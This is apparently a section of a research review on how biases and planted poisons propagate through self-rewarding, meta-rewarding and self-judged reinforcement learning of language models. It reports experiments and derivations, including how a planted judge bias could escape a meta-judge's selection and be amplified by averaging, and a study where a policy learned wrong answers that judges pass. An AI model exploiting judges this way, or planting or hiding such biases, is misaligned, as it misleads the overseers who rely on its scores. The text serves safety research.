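Hahm and colleagues ran the process for five rounds in total to see whether fresh labels would correct the bias. After each round, the best-performing model wrote four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the researchers added the resulting pairs to all the earlier ones. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy.

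| Round | Keyword only in the chosen response | Keyword in both responses | Keyword in neither | Growth of the keyword during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | fast, towards 1.0 |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | similar to round 1 |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | similar to round 1 |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | slower |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | much slower |

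The new pairs lost their contrast faster than the table suggests, because each row includes pairs from earlier rounds. If every prompt produced one pair, the percentages imply that about 97% of the pairs added in round two had the keyword in both responses, and about 3% had it only in the chosen response. But the roughly 2,100 pairs from round one with the keyword only in the chosen response stayed in the data and could keep training each new reward model to favour it, which may be why growth didn't slow until round four.

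Stored outputs can also sustain contamination outside a model's weights. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that save and reuse their own tools. For three of the six models running these agents, contamination persisted after the planted malicious tools were gone, because the agents had already saved copies.

Each round of Hahm and colleagues' experiment started again from the initial policy. The slowdown therefore reflects how quickly the keyword spread within a round, not the loss of a bias that a model had already acquired. Quality also improved more slowly in round five, because the reward model had less information for telling this policy's good answers from its bad ones.

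Restarting helped less here than in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, where the original model had never received the trait. Hahm and colleagues' initial policy already linked the keyword to quality, so each restart restored the conditions that had made the keyword spread.

### Why contrast may explain the difference

In the continued DPO runs, traits could keep growing until they reached an extreme, while the keyword's growth slowed as more pairs contained it in both responses. A likely reason is a difference in contrast, which is how often the chosen response has the tendency and the rejected response lacks it. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, which used different models, training methods and starting weights. Nobody has varied contrast alone.

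A simple calculation shows how contrast could keep a trait growing. Let $p$ be the share of the current model's responses that have the trait, and $q$ the share of the original model's responses that have it. If the chosen response always comes from the current model and the rejected one from the original, and the two are independent, the net share of pairs that favour the trait is

$$p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q$$

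With $q$ fixed at 5%, this net share is 5% when 10% of the current model's responses have the trait, 45% when half do, and 95% when all do. The labels therefore favour the trait more consistently as it becomes more common.

If one model writes both responses, as in a self-rewarding loop, the exposure formula implies that the contrast between them eventually disappears instead. A planted bias might therefore grow for a while and then level off once nearly every response has the favoured feature. The policy would still have the bias, but the labels would no longer strengthen or correct it.

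Roe and colleagues explain their results similarly. They expect a trait to grow whenever the model that writes the rejected responses shows less of it than the model that writes the chosen ones. The "lucky" trait still grew reliably when they took the rejected responses from the model of two rounds earlier instead of the original model.

In that version, $q$ rises along with $p$, so the labels favour the trait only while newer models have more of it than older ones. If the calculation is right, the trait should stop growing once successive models have the same amount of it, and a chance drop could reverse the direction of training.

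The next table compares how the two experiments and Yuan and colleagues' loop produce their training data.

| | Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Hahm and colleagues, five rounds | Yuan and colleagues' loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new chosen responses | previous round's model | best model from the previous round | current model |
| Source of new rejected responses | original model | best model from the previous round | current model |
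| How the chosen response is picked | fixed rule | GPT-4.1 | current model's scores |
| Starting weights for each round | previous round's | initial policy's | previous round's |
| Old pairs kept | no | yes | no |
| Contrast in new pairs once every response has the feature | high | none | none |

Yuan and colleagues' loop carries its weights from one round to the next, as the continued DPO runs do, but like the five-round experiment, it has no built-in contrast. It also trains each round only on new pairs, so one-sided pairs from early rounds would not stay in the data as they did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. This makes unlimited growth less likely than the DPO results alone would suggest. But because the weights carry over, a habit that spreads before the contrast disappears would still be present in the next round.

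Neither experiment covers how a changing judge could affect these results. GPT-4.1 ranked responses by the same standard in every round. In a self-rewarding loop, training might strengthen the judge's bias, weaken it, or shift it to another feature that still varies between responses. For example, a judge that first rewards any mention of a brand could later reward the answer that mentions it most often. This would restore a contrast between responses even though all of them already named the brand.

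### Planted judges over one or two rounds

On the judge's side, the closest multi-round evidence comes from Magistrali and colleagues, who ran a second round of their experiment with number sequences and animal preferences. The model trained in the first round wrote new sequences, and the biased judge labelled them again. The preference became stronger in some cases, according to the main text, which is more cautious than the abstract's claim that such traits "even strengthen" over repeated rounds.

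A stronger effect in the second round does not show that the bias reinforced itself, because the judge was a separate copy of the model with the same instruction to love the animal each time. A judge with a constant bias can also strengthen the effect over rounds. In the two-variable model with $d = 0.9$ and $g = 0.4$, a frozen judge with a bias of 1 raises the policy's bias from 0.40 after one round to 0.76 after two. A test of self-reinforcement would need the trained model to do the judging without a new instruction to love the animal.

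These results also suggest that the contrast between paired responses matters. For cats, Magistrali and colleagues compared a model trained on the judge's labels with one trained on the same labels reversed. On the study's preference scale, the two models differed by 13.34 after DPO but only 1.22 after supervised fine-tuning, which uses one response from each pair. DPO also had up to three times as many training examples, so contrast may explain only part of the gap.

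Kim and Choi followed hidden animal preferences through 80 training steps with a fixed judge. To check that the judge's preference caused the change in the policy, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the paired judges. The transfer disappeared in the two of their set-ups where they tried this, with eight pairs of runs in each.

In another set-up, the judge's animal preference had no more effect on its scores for the starting policy's responses than ordinary variation between judges would produce. The effect emerged as the policy's responses changed during training, although the judge stayed the same, and the policy then acquired the preference. Auditing a judge only on responses from before training could therefore miss a bias that affects scores later. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge would also be changing during training.

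## Biases that grew without an attacker in self-rewarding and meta-rewarding training

Every language-model judge starts with some biases, so even runs without an attacker can show what self-rewarding training does to them. A preference for long answers leads to the same training pairs whether an attacker planted it or it came from pretraining. If this preference grows over rounds in ordinary runs, a planted one could grow too.

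The comparison with ordinary drift works best for biases that are always active and concern a common feature. Every answer has a length, and every pair of answers has a first and a second position, so length and position biases affect training from the first round. A bias towards a rare brand name, or one that is active only when a trigger appears, would affect far fewer pairs, and we can infer little about it from ordinary drift.

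### Answers that got longer

In the original self-rewarding loop, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters for $M_1$ to 1,552 for $M_2$ and 2,552 for $M_3$. (Yuan and colleagues give no unit, but later work reports length on this benchmark in characters.) Length rose by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The second round had 75% more training pairs, which may explain the larger increase.

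These figures don't prove that the judge favoured length, because Yuan and colleagues did not test whether it preferred the longer of two equally good answers. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their scores. The judge's agreement with people rose by 3 points over the same two rounds, so a judge can become more accurate overall while its loop keeps shifting one feature of the answers, such as length, in one direction.

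Many judges favour longer responses more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that compares judge models with human annotators in several languages, found that when the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B favoured longer responses by 11.3 and 9.9 points more than people did, but Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less. Whether response length drifts, and in which direction, may therefore depend on the starting model.

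Growth in answer length can also level off. Wang and colleagues (*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025) reran the original method for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. The average AlpacaEval answer had 1,324 characters before the loop and 1,567, 1,789, 1,865 and 1,882 after successive rounds, so growth slowed from 18% in the first round to 1% in the last. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, answers stayed slightly shorter than before the loop. The researchers did not investigate why length levelled off. The judge may have stopped favouring longer answers, or the candidates may have become too similar in length for the preference to matter.

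### Training the judge on its own judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) considered the lack of judge training in Yuan and colleagues' loop a major limitation, because if the judge does not improve, the policy may stop improving or learn to exploit the judge's flaws. They added a meta-judge to address this.

Meta-rewarding training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. It then ran for four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. A full round included judge training.

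1. The model writes seven responses to each prompt, or 35,000 in total.
2. As judge, it writes eleven judgments of each response, using the same five-point scoring guide as the original loop. The average of the valid scores becomes the response's score.
3. For each prompt, the procedure forms a preference pair from the scored responses, with a correction for length.
4. It also selects the response whose eleven scores vary most, because the judge seems least certain about that one.
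5. As meta-judge, the model compares the judgments of the selected response two at a time and decides which is more accurate. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the model sees each pair in both orders, which makes up to 110 comparisons per prompt.
6. The procedure converts the results into an Elo score for each judgment, as in chess ratings. The judgment with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
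7. DPO trains the model on the response pairs and the judgment pairs together. The new model fills all three roles in the next round.

The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments. Wu and colleagues dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded a length limit to stop the judge from becoming wordier.

The Elo step tries to correct for a meta-judge that favours one position. For judgments $m$ and $n$, the weighted number of wins for $m$ is

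$$W_{mn} = \omega_1\,[m \text{ wins when shown first}] + \omega_2\,[m \text{ wins when shown second}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weight $\omega_1$ is the share of all wins that came from the second position, and $\omega_2$ is the share that came from the first, so a win from the favoured position counts for less. The Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximize

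$$\sum_{m,n} W_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in DPO.

Showing the meta-judge each pair of judgments in both orders keeps position bias from favoring either one. But if the meta-judge always picks whichever judgment comes first, each gets one win of equal weight and the pair counts as a tie, so the comparison doesn't show which judgment is better.

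### Correcting for length

The correction in step 3 depends on a setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the scores for a prompt run from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, all responses scoring within $\rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$ of the top score count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the chosen response. Among those within the same distance of the lowest score, the longest becomes the rejected response.

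In the basil example, the scores ran from 2.33 to 4.33. With $\rho = 0.4$, the top band would contain the specific answer C and the thin answer A, and the bottom band would contain the rambling answer B and the off-topic answer D. If A is shorter than C and B is longer than D, the training pair would prefer A over B instead of C over D. The model would then learn more about being brief than being specific.

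Wu and colleagues strengthened the correction as training went on. They set $\rho$ to 0 in the first round (with a separate limit on the length of chosen responses), to 0.32 in the second and third, and to 0.4 in the fourth. The average answer stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout.

Tests in the fourth round show that the correction limited growth in answer length. The average answer had 2,064 characters after the third round. A fourth round without the correction raised this to 2,212, while a $\rho$ of 0.35 kept it level. In a comparison loop without a meta-judge, the fourth round raised the average from 1,967 to 2,063 without the correction and to 2,005 with a $\rho$ of 0.1.

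The pressure towards longer answers therefore remained after three rounds in both loops. It may have been stronger in the loop that had trained its judge, but the comparison uses only one run of each. Some of the pressure may have come from longer answers being better. The correction changes which responses enter the training pairs, not how the judge scores them. Wu and colleagues could design it only because they already suspected length, whereas a developer would not know which feature an attacker had chosen.

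### How the meta-judge changed

The meta-judge's preferences changed sharply between the first and second rounds.

| How often the meta-judge preferred | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| the judgment shown first, all pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| the judgment shown first, pairs with the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| the judgment shown first, pairs with different scores | 41.1% | 56.2% |

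Only one round of training separates the two columns. The first-round meta-judge had not yet been through the loop, and the second-round meta-judge was the model that the first round produced. The odds that the meta-judge would prefer the more generous of two judgments rose from 1.7:1 to about 42:1.

The preference probably reinforced itself. In the first round, the meta-judge already favoured generous judgments somewhat, so more of them probably became the chosen examples. DPO then made the model more likely to write generous judgments, and the same weights compared judgments in the next round. Wu and colleagues did not isolate this mechanism, and some of the generous judgments may have been more accurate. But it is hard to believe that the higher score was more accurate in 97.7% of cases.

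Training on judgments adds a term to the two-variable model. If the meta-judge's bias is proportional to the judge's bias $b$, the judge's equation becomes

$$b' = (r + e)\,b + c\,a$$

where $e$ is the amount that the meta-judge's choices add back in each round. The judge's bias can now grow without any help from the policy if $r + e$ exceeds 1. With the earlier value of $r = 0.5$, this requires $e$ to be above 0.5. The published percentages don't give a value for $e$, and a bias towards high scores may not behave like a bias towards a brand. This possibility also matters for newer systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes research agents that revise their own scoring guides, for example.

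Training reversed the meta-judge's position bias instead of strengthening it. The meta-judge at first slightly favoured the judgment shown second, but later favoured the one shown first. An attacker who planted a bias in a judge therefore could not be sure that training would preserve its direction.

By the second round, position had become especially important when two judgments gave the same score, with the one shown first winning 87.8% of the time. If every such pair was compared in both orders, at most about a quarter of the pairs had a consistent winner. In the rest, the winner depended only on the order, so the comparisons did not show which judgment was more accurate.

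Wu and colleagues report that the position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. The last two rounds trained the model only on pairs of responses. Wu and colleagues give no meta-judge statistics after the second round, so it is unknown whether these biases persisted, grew or faded once judge training stopped.

Position biases are common in judges outside such loops too. *PRIMEAPE* finds that its judges favour the first response for every criterion and language it tests. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop, for a program that makes explainer videos, that the bias may have affected. On one topic, only the judge that decided the round preferred the new version, and all of its votes for the new version came when that version was shown second. The researchers did not adopt the change.

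### Higher scores for similar answers

The judge also began to give higher scores. Wu and colleagues had judges from different stages score the original chat model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. Better answers cannot explain the rise, because all the responses came from the original model.

This generosity can make more answers tie near the top of the scale. Wu and colleagues report the judge's agreement with human rankings both with and without ties. If a tie counts as half an agreement, these figures imply that the judge tied about 10% of pairs before the loop, 35% after the first round and 9% after the second. By the second round, the judge had started to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the scoring guide allows only whole points. This may have separated answers that would otherwise have tied.

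When scores crowd near the top of the scale, a planted bonus has less room to raise them. But if the differences between answers shrink to a tenth of a point while the bonus stays the same size, even a small bonus will decide which answer wins in many more pairs.

### Better answers, but little lasting change in the judge

The policy improved despite these biases. The next table compares the full method with the loop that has the length correction but no meta-judge. The length-controlled win rate is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons the model wins against GPT-4 Turbo, statistically adjusted for length.

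| Stage | Win rate, with meta-judge | Win rate, without | Agreement with people, with meta-judge | Agreement with people, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
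| Round 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The meta-judge accounts for about 4 points of the final win rate, and most of the improvement came without it. The full method raised the Arena-Hard score from 20.6% to 29.1%. Other language models judged both benchmarks, but the improvement is too large to dismiss as drift towards longer answers, which the adjustment and the correction both counteract.

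The judge's agreement with people dropped, rose and then fell back, ending almost where it had started. The test used 580 responses to 190 prompts, or about 600 pairs, so differences of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), acknowledged that the improvement did not last and suggested that the model's own responses, on which the judge trained, had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this explanation. The preprint's peer-reviewed version (2025) has the same figures but mentions only the increase.

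The results are slightly better when measured by agreement with GPT-4. In one test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 then compared the two. Agreement rose from 55.8% for the original model to 64.5% after four rounds. However, the loop without a meta-judge reached 64.4%, so there is little evidence that training the judge on its own judgments improved it.

The meta-judge that preferred the higher score 97.7% of the time selected the judgments for the second round, and that round produced the judge that agreed most with people. A developer who looked for a planted bias by tracking only this agreement would have seen the run's best result just after the meta-judge's preferences had become extreme.

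### What eleven judgments would do to a planted bias

Wu and colleagues planted no bias, but the design of their loop allows two inferences about what would happen to one.

Averaging eleven judgments per answer would make a planted bias more effective, because it reduces the noise in the scores but not the bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, the judge's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half a point, and one answer receives a planted bonus of half a point. The answer with the bonus wins about 76% of the time with one judgment per answer and about 99% of the time with eleven.

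The second is that the loop would tend to miss a bias that the judge applies consistently. The meta-judge compares judgments only for the response whose scores vary most, and a point added for a brand name in every judgment doesn't increase that variation. If the loop still selected the response for other reasons, all eleven judgments would contain the bonus, so comparing them couldn't penalize it.

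A bias that appears in only some judgments would probably become more frequent. If the judge adds an extra point about half the time, the scores vary more, so the loop is more likely to select that response. The meta-judge would then compare judgments with and without the extra point. By the second round it almost always preferred the higher score, so DPO would train the judge to add the point more often. The bias could become constant, and the selection step would then tend not to select the affected responses.

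### When the responses in a pair become alike

Wang and colleagues found that, over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The trained model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar. Wang and colleagues did not measure the judge's agreement with people over these rounds.

They explain this by pointing out that the model's worst answers improve along with its best. They also prove a bound on the part of the DPO update that distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one:

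$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two responses. As these become identical, the update disappears, provided that $C$ does not grow in the meantime. $C$ differs from pair to pair, and the proof shows only that it is finite for each one.

This is the best direct evidence that the contrast between two responses fades when one model writes both, as the calculations in the previous section predicted. It isn't conclusive, because the gap in GPT-4o-mini's scores would also shrink if the trained model became worse at choosing between its own responses.

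Wang and colleagues' remedy might also help a planted bias keep growing. Their method replaces the rejected response with the original model's worst response whenever that one scores lower. It also takes some chosen responses from a temporary model that has had extra training. With about the same computation, its win rate on AlpacaEval was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the standard loop, and the advantage remained after adjusting for length.

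But the same pairing of newer chosen responses with older rejected ones made traits grow in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments. Answers averaged 2,063 characters after two rounds of the new method, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of the standard one, which is consistent with a similar effect. Nobody has tried the new method with a planted bias.

Replacing the judge with an outside model can introduce a different bias. When Wang and colleagues used Auto-J, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, in the standard loop, the final win rate rose from 19.7% to 28.9%. The length-controlled win rate was 19.6%, about the same as the 19.9% for self-judging, although Auto-J kept a clear lead on Arena-Hard. Wu and colleagues tried a 34-billion-parameter reward model for one round, which produced a length-controlled win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for their own method. They suspect that the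 reward model favoured length.

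## Self-judged reinforcement learning and the reward for confident mistakes

Each round of DPO trains on judgments that the model made before the round began, so the labels stay fixed while the weights change hundreds of times. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses, scores them and updates its weights, then writes and scores the next group with the new weights. An error in the rewards can therefore affect later responses and their scores within a single run.

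These updates can be frequent. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses 64 prompts per update, with eight responses per prompt. At that rate, a self-judged run would change its judge about 62 times over 4,000 prompts, whereas Yuan and colleagues used one judge throughout their first round of about 4,000 pairs.

A planted bias might spread faster under these conditions, though nobody has tested this. If the model writes 16 responses per prompt, a feature that appears in 1% of responses will be present in some but not all of the responses for about 15% of prompts, compared with 4% if it writes four. Each update that makes the feature more common also increases the contrast in the next groups of responses, whereas in DPO the candidates change only after a round finishes.

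Training against a separate judge can also make a policy improve and then deteriorate, so this pattern alone doesn't show that shared weights were to blame. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a separate, specially trained judge reached a quality rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step.

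### Noise, coupling and skew

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that self-rewarding reinforcement learning goes wrong when a model gives high rewards to mistakes it makes confidently. The rewards make those mistakes more likely, which raises the model's confidence in them and so raises the next rewards. The paper uses noise, coupling and skew to measure this process. Of these, only coupling can be measured without questions that have known answers.

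Suppose the model writes $G$ responses to a question. Let $r_i$ be the reward that training uses for response $i$, and let $r_i^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Noise* is the average size of the error:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|$$

*Coupling* compares $r_i$ with $\tilde r_i$, the reward the response would receive if the policy that wrote it did all the scoring:

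$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

When a single model rewards itself by majority vote, the two rewards are identical and coupling is 1. It falls below 1 only when something else contributes to the reward.

*Skew* shows whether the errors tend to be rewards that wrong answers should not have received or rewards that correct answers should have received but did not. Let $FP$ be the average excess reward, $FN$ the average missing reward, and $a$ the share of correct responses. Then

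$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{FN}{FP} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The last term is the ratio that would result if errors were equally likely on correct and wrong responses. A negative value means the rewards are skewed towards over-reward.

### A majority that is wrong

An invented example shows how the measures work. A model answers "What is 47 // 6 + 5?" ten times. The // means division with the remainder dropped, so the correct answer is 12, but six responses round the division up and give 13.

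| Answer | Responses | True reward | Majority-vote reward | Reward equal to the answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Majority voting rewards the six responses that give the wrong answer, 13, and gives no reward to the three correct ones. The remaining response gives 4, which is also wrong, and rightly gets no reward. Nine of the ten rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.9. Using each answer's share of the responses as the reward lowers the noise to 0.58, but 13 still gets the highest reward.

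GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Under majority voting, this gives +0.82 to each response that says 13 and −1.22 to all the others. The share-based reward gives +0.78 to 13, −0.89 to 12 and −2.00 to 4. Training still pushes the model away from the correct answer, 12, but less strongly. Tan and colleagues prove that the share-based reward is closer to the truth than a wrong majority vote whenever the correct answer is at least the second most common.

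If the model eventually answers 13 every time, all ten responses will receive the same reward. GRPO then has no differences in reward to compare, so the question stops affecting the weights and the mistake remains.

The skew formula makes sense only for a set of questions and works poorly on this one alone. Missing rewards average 0.3 and excess rewards 0.6, a ratio of 0.5. Subtracting 3/7 leaves +0.07, which formally indicates under-reward even though excess rewards are twice as common. The result changes when the calculation includes questions that the model usually gets right. If a second question has nine correct responses out of ten, majority voting makes no errors on it, and the overall share of correct responses rises to 60%. The skew over both questions is then 0.5 − 1.5, or −1.0.

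Noise and skew don't apply directly to a preference for a brand, because an open-ended answer has no true reward. A researcher could use a clean twin's scores in place of the true reward, and the noise would then be the average size of the planted bias. But a bias could be small on average and still decide many close comparisons.

### Errors injected on purpose

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 375,000 generated arithmetic problems to separate the effects of noise, coupling and skew. They started with true rewards, then flipped some at random to set the amount of noise, used unequal flip rates to set the skew, and linked the corruption to the model's current predictions to set the coupling.

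More noise lowered the final accuracy and, at intermediate levels, also slowed training. Still more noise caused accuracy to collapse. For the same total noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones, because it trains the model towards a wrong answer rather than just weakening the training signal for the correct one.

Tighter coupling helped training when the majority answer was correct, but strengthened updates in the wrong direction when it was wrong. Errors that depended on the policy's own predictions did substantially more harm than the same amount of unrelated noise. The random flips in Zhu and colleagues' experiment may therefore understate the damage from errors that follow what the model already tends to write.

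The experiment resembles poisoning because the rewards were corrupted deliberately and in a controlled way. But the corruption came from outside the model, and nobody altered the weights that produced the judgments. The experiment also measured arithmetic accuracy, not whether the model acquired a chosen behavior. It supports the claim that coupled errors can reinforce themselves, but it doesn't show whether a bias planted in the shared weights would stay coupled as those weights change.

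In a second test, the researchers ran ordinary majority-vote training and corrected some of its reward errors as they occurred.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 57.6% |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of undeserved rewards | 83.1% |
| all undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
| all missing rewards | 74.8% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that undeserved rewards are the main bottleneck. However, the table's comparison is uneven. A wrong majority always creates at least as many undeserved rewards as missing ones, so correcting all the undeserved rewards can mean changing many more rewards than correcting all the missing ones. The earlier experiment kept the total noise equal, so it is better evidence of how much harm each kind of error does.

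The majority-vote rule may also explain why correcting the undeserved rewards worked so well. In the example with 13, removing them leaves every response with a reward of zero, so GRPO ignores the question. The 96.0% run must have learned only from questions where the majority was correct. Restoring the missing rewards instead would give 12 and 13 the same reward, and the model would still learn to write the wrong answer. A loop may not need the correct answer to every question, as long as it can identify which of its answers to leave out.

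### Written verdicts in the same experiments

Tan and colleagues also tested training in which the model judged its own answers. These judge-based rewards were less coupled to the policy's confidence overall, but they could remain strongly coupled on wrong responses, where coupling is most harmful because it strengthens mistakes. The measurement needs some caution, because if the policy is also the judge, its written score is the reward it would give itself, and the formula taken literally would always yield 1. The lower values imply some other comparison, which the definition does not specify.

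Self-judging lowered accuracy in two set-ups and raised it in three. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged itself while training on about 17,000 competition problems, and its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 25.7% to 13.4%. Llama-3.1-8B also got worse on a different maths dataset, from 13.5% to 10.9%. In the other three set-ups, two on arithmetic and one on questions from many subjects, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points. A written judge can therefore damage a model within one run, even without an attacker.

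### Rewards from more than one model

Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), which trains several copies of a model and uses all their answers to set the rewards. The main version has two copies.

1. Each copy writes eight responses to a question, and the procedure pools the 16 answers.
2. The pooled majority provides a hard reward of 1 or 0, and each answer's share of the pool provides a soft reward.
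3. The procedure mixes the two rewards. The more confident the copies are in the pooled majority, the more the hard reward counts.
4. It then selects which responses to train on, and keeps fewer responses with the majority answer when confidence in that answer is low.
5. The copies train on different questions, which makes them diverge. At the end, the procedure merges their weights into a single model.

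The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column gives the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of rewards | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| no reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| model's own written verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| answer's share of responses | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
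| Co-rewarding, the best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| verified answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER's accuracy was 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) higher than that of the best self-rewarding baseline and 1.4 points (3.6%) lower than that of training with verified answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, its lead over the best baseline was only 0.3 points. On the arithmetic problems, the small Qwen model reached 71.5% with four copies, compared with 93.2% with verified answers.

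All the self-rewarding methods reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once. The responses probably became less varied, as they did in Wang and colleagues' DPO rounds. Less variety would eventually leave fewer differences between responses for a planted bias to act on, but it would also leave fewer correct alternatives to compete with a planted answer.

RLER also made training steadier. Among checkpoints close to the best one, the variance in accuracy was about 32 for majority voting and 2 for RLER, or standard deviations of roughly 5.7 and 1.4 points. Anyone comparing a poisoned majority-vote run with a clean one would need enough runs and checkpoints to distinguish the effect of poisoning from this variation.

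The ensemble did not remove the false rewards. When the pooled majority was wrong, the selection step reduced noise from 65.5% to 50.5%. The copies also start from the same checkpoint and diverge only during training. If an attacker had already made a wrong answer the most common one in that checkpoint, both copies would start by voting for it.

### Wrong answers that judges learn to pass

Majority voting makes the link between confidence and reward explicit, but a policy can also learn to exploit a judge that reads and scores each answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested judges that see a question and a proposed answer but no reference answer. Zhou trained the policy with small rounds of DPO instead of online reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows what a policy learns from such a judge, but not how quickly errors would feed back in an online run.

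In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. The same model scored them from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 passed. Training then paired passing answers with failing ones. Zhou also checked the final answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in any prompt or training signal. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using a restricted answer format that suppressed its step-by-step reasoning.

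After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy had barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou replaced the judge's reward with a check for the correct answer, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed the same. The judge's rewards, not DPO itself, therefore caused the inflation.

The policy had learned to make mistakes that the judge would pass. On a subset of 128 questions, Zhou used the original judge to score answers from before and after training, and the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 89%. The judge's weights were the same both times, so it had not become more lenient. The wrong answers that passed had clean structure and bad arithmetic, and they were shorter than before, so the rise did not come from the length bias seen in other loops.

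A simple identity sets a limit on the inflation. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass and $m$ the share of correct answers that fail, then

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

If a policy is right 20% of the time, its self-judged score can exceed its accuracy by up to 80 points, and for this policy the gap reached 73.5. On another set of maths questions, where the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The score was not inflated on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The danger is greatest when the model is often wrong, as it may be on the difficult problems where human labels are hardest to get.

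In a five-round version, the pass rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there while accuracy remained flat, though nobody had planted this tendency. The pass rate may have plateaued because training had few pairs of passing and failing answers left with which to push the scores higher or bring them back down. By the exposure formula, with four independent answers per question, about 73% of questions would have both a passing and a failing answer at a pass rate of 71.6%, but only 23% would at 93.8%.

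The outcome also depended on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate stayed about the same or fell slightly.

### Why asking more judges did not help

Zhou gave the Qwen policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows the results from one run.

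| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The wrong answers exploited a weakness that the judges shared. Training the policy directly against the three judges' unanimous verdict raised the share of its wrong answers that they passed from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. These results are less informative about a planted bias, which a judge from another developer would probably not share.

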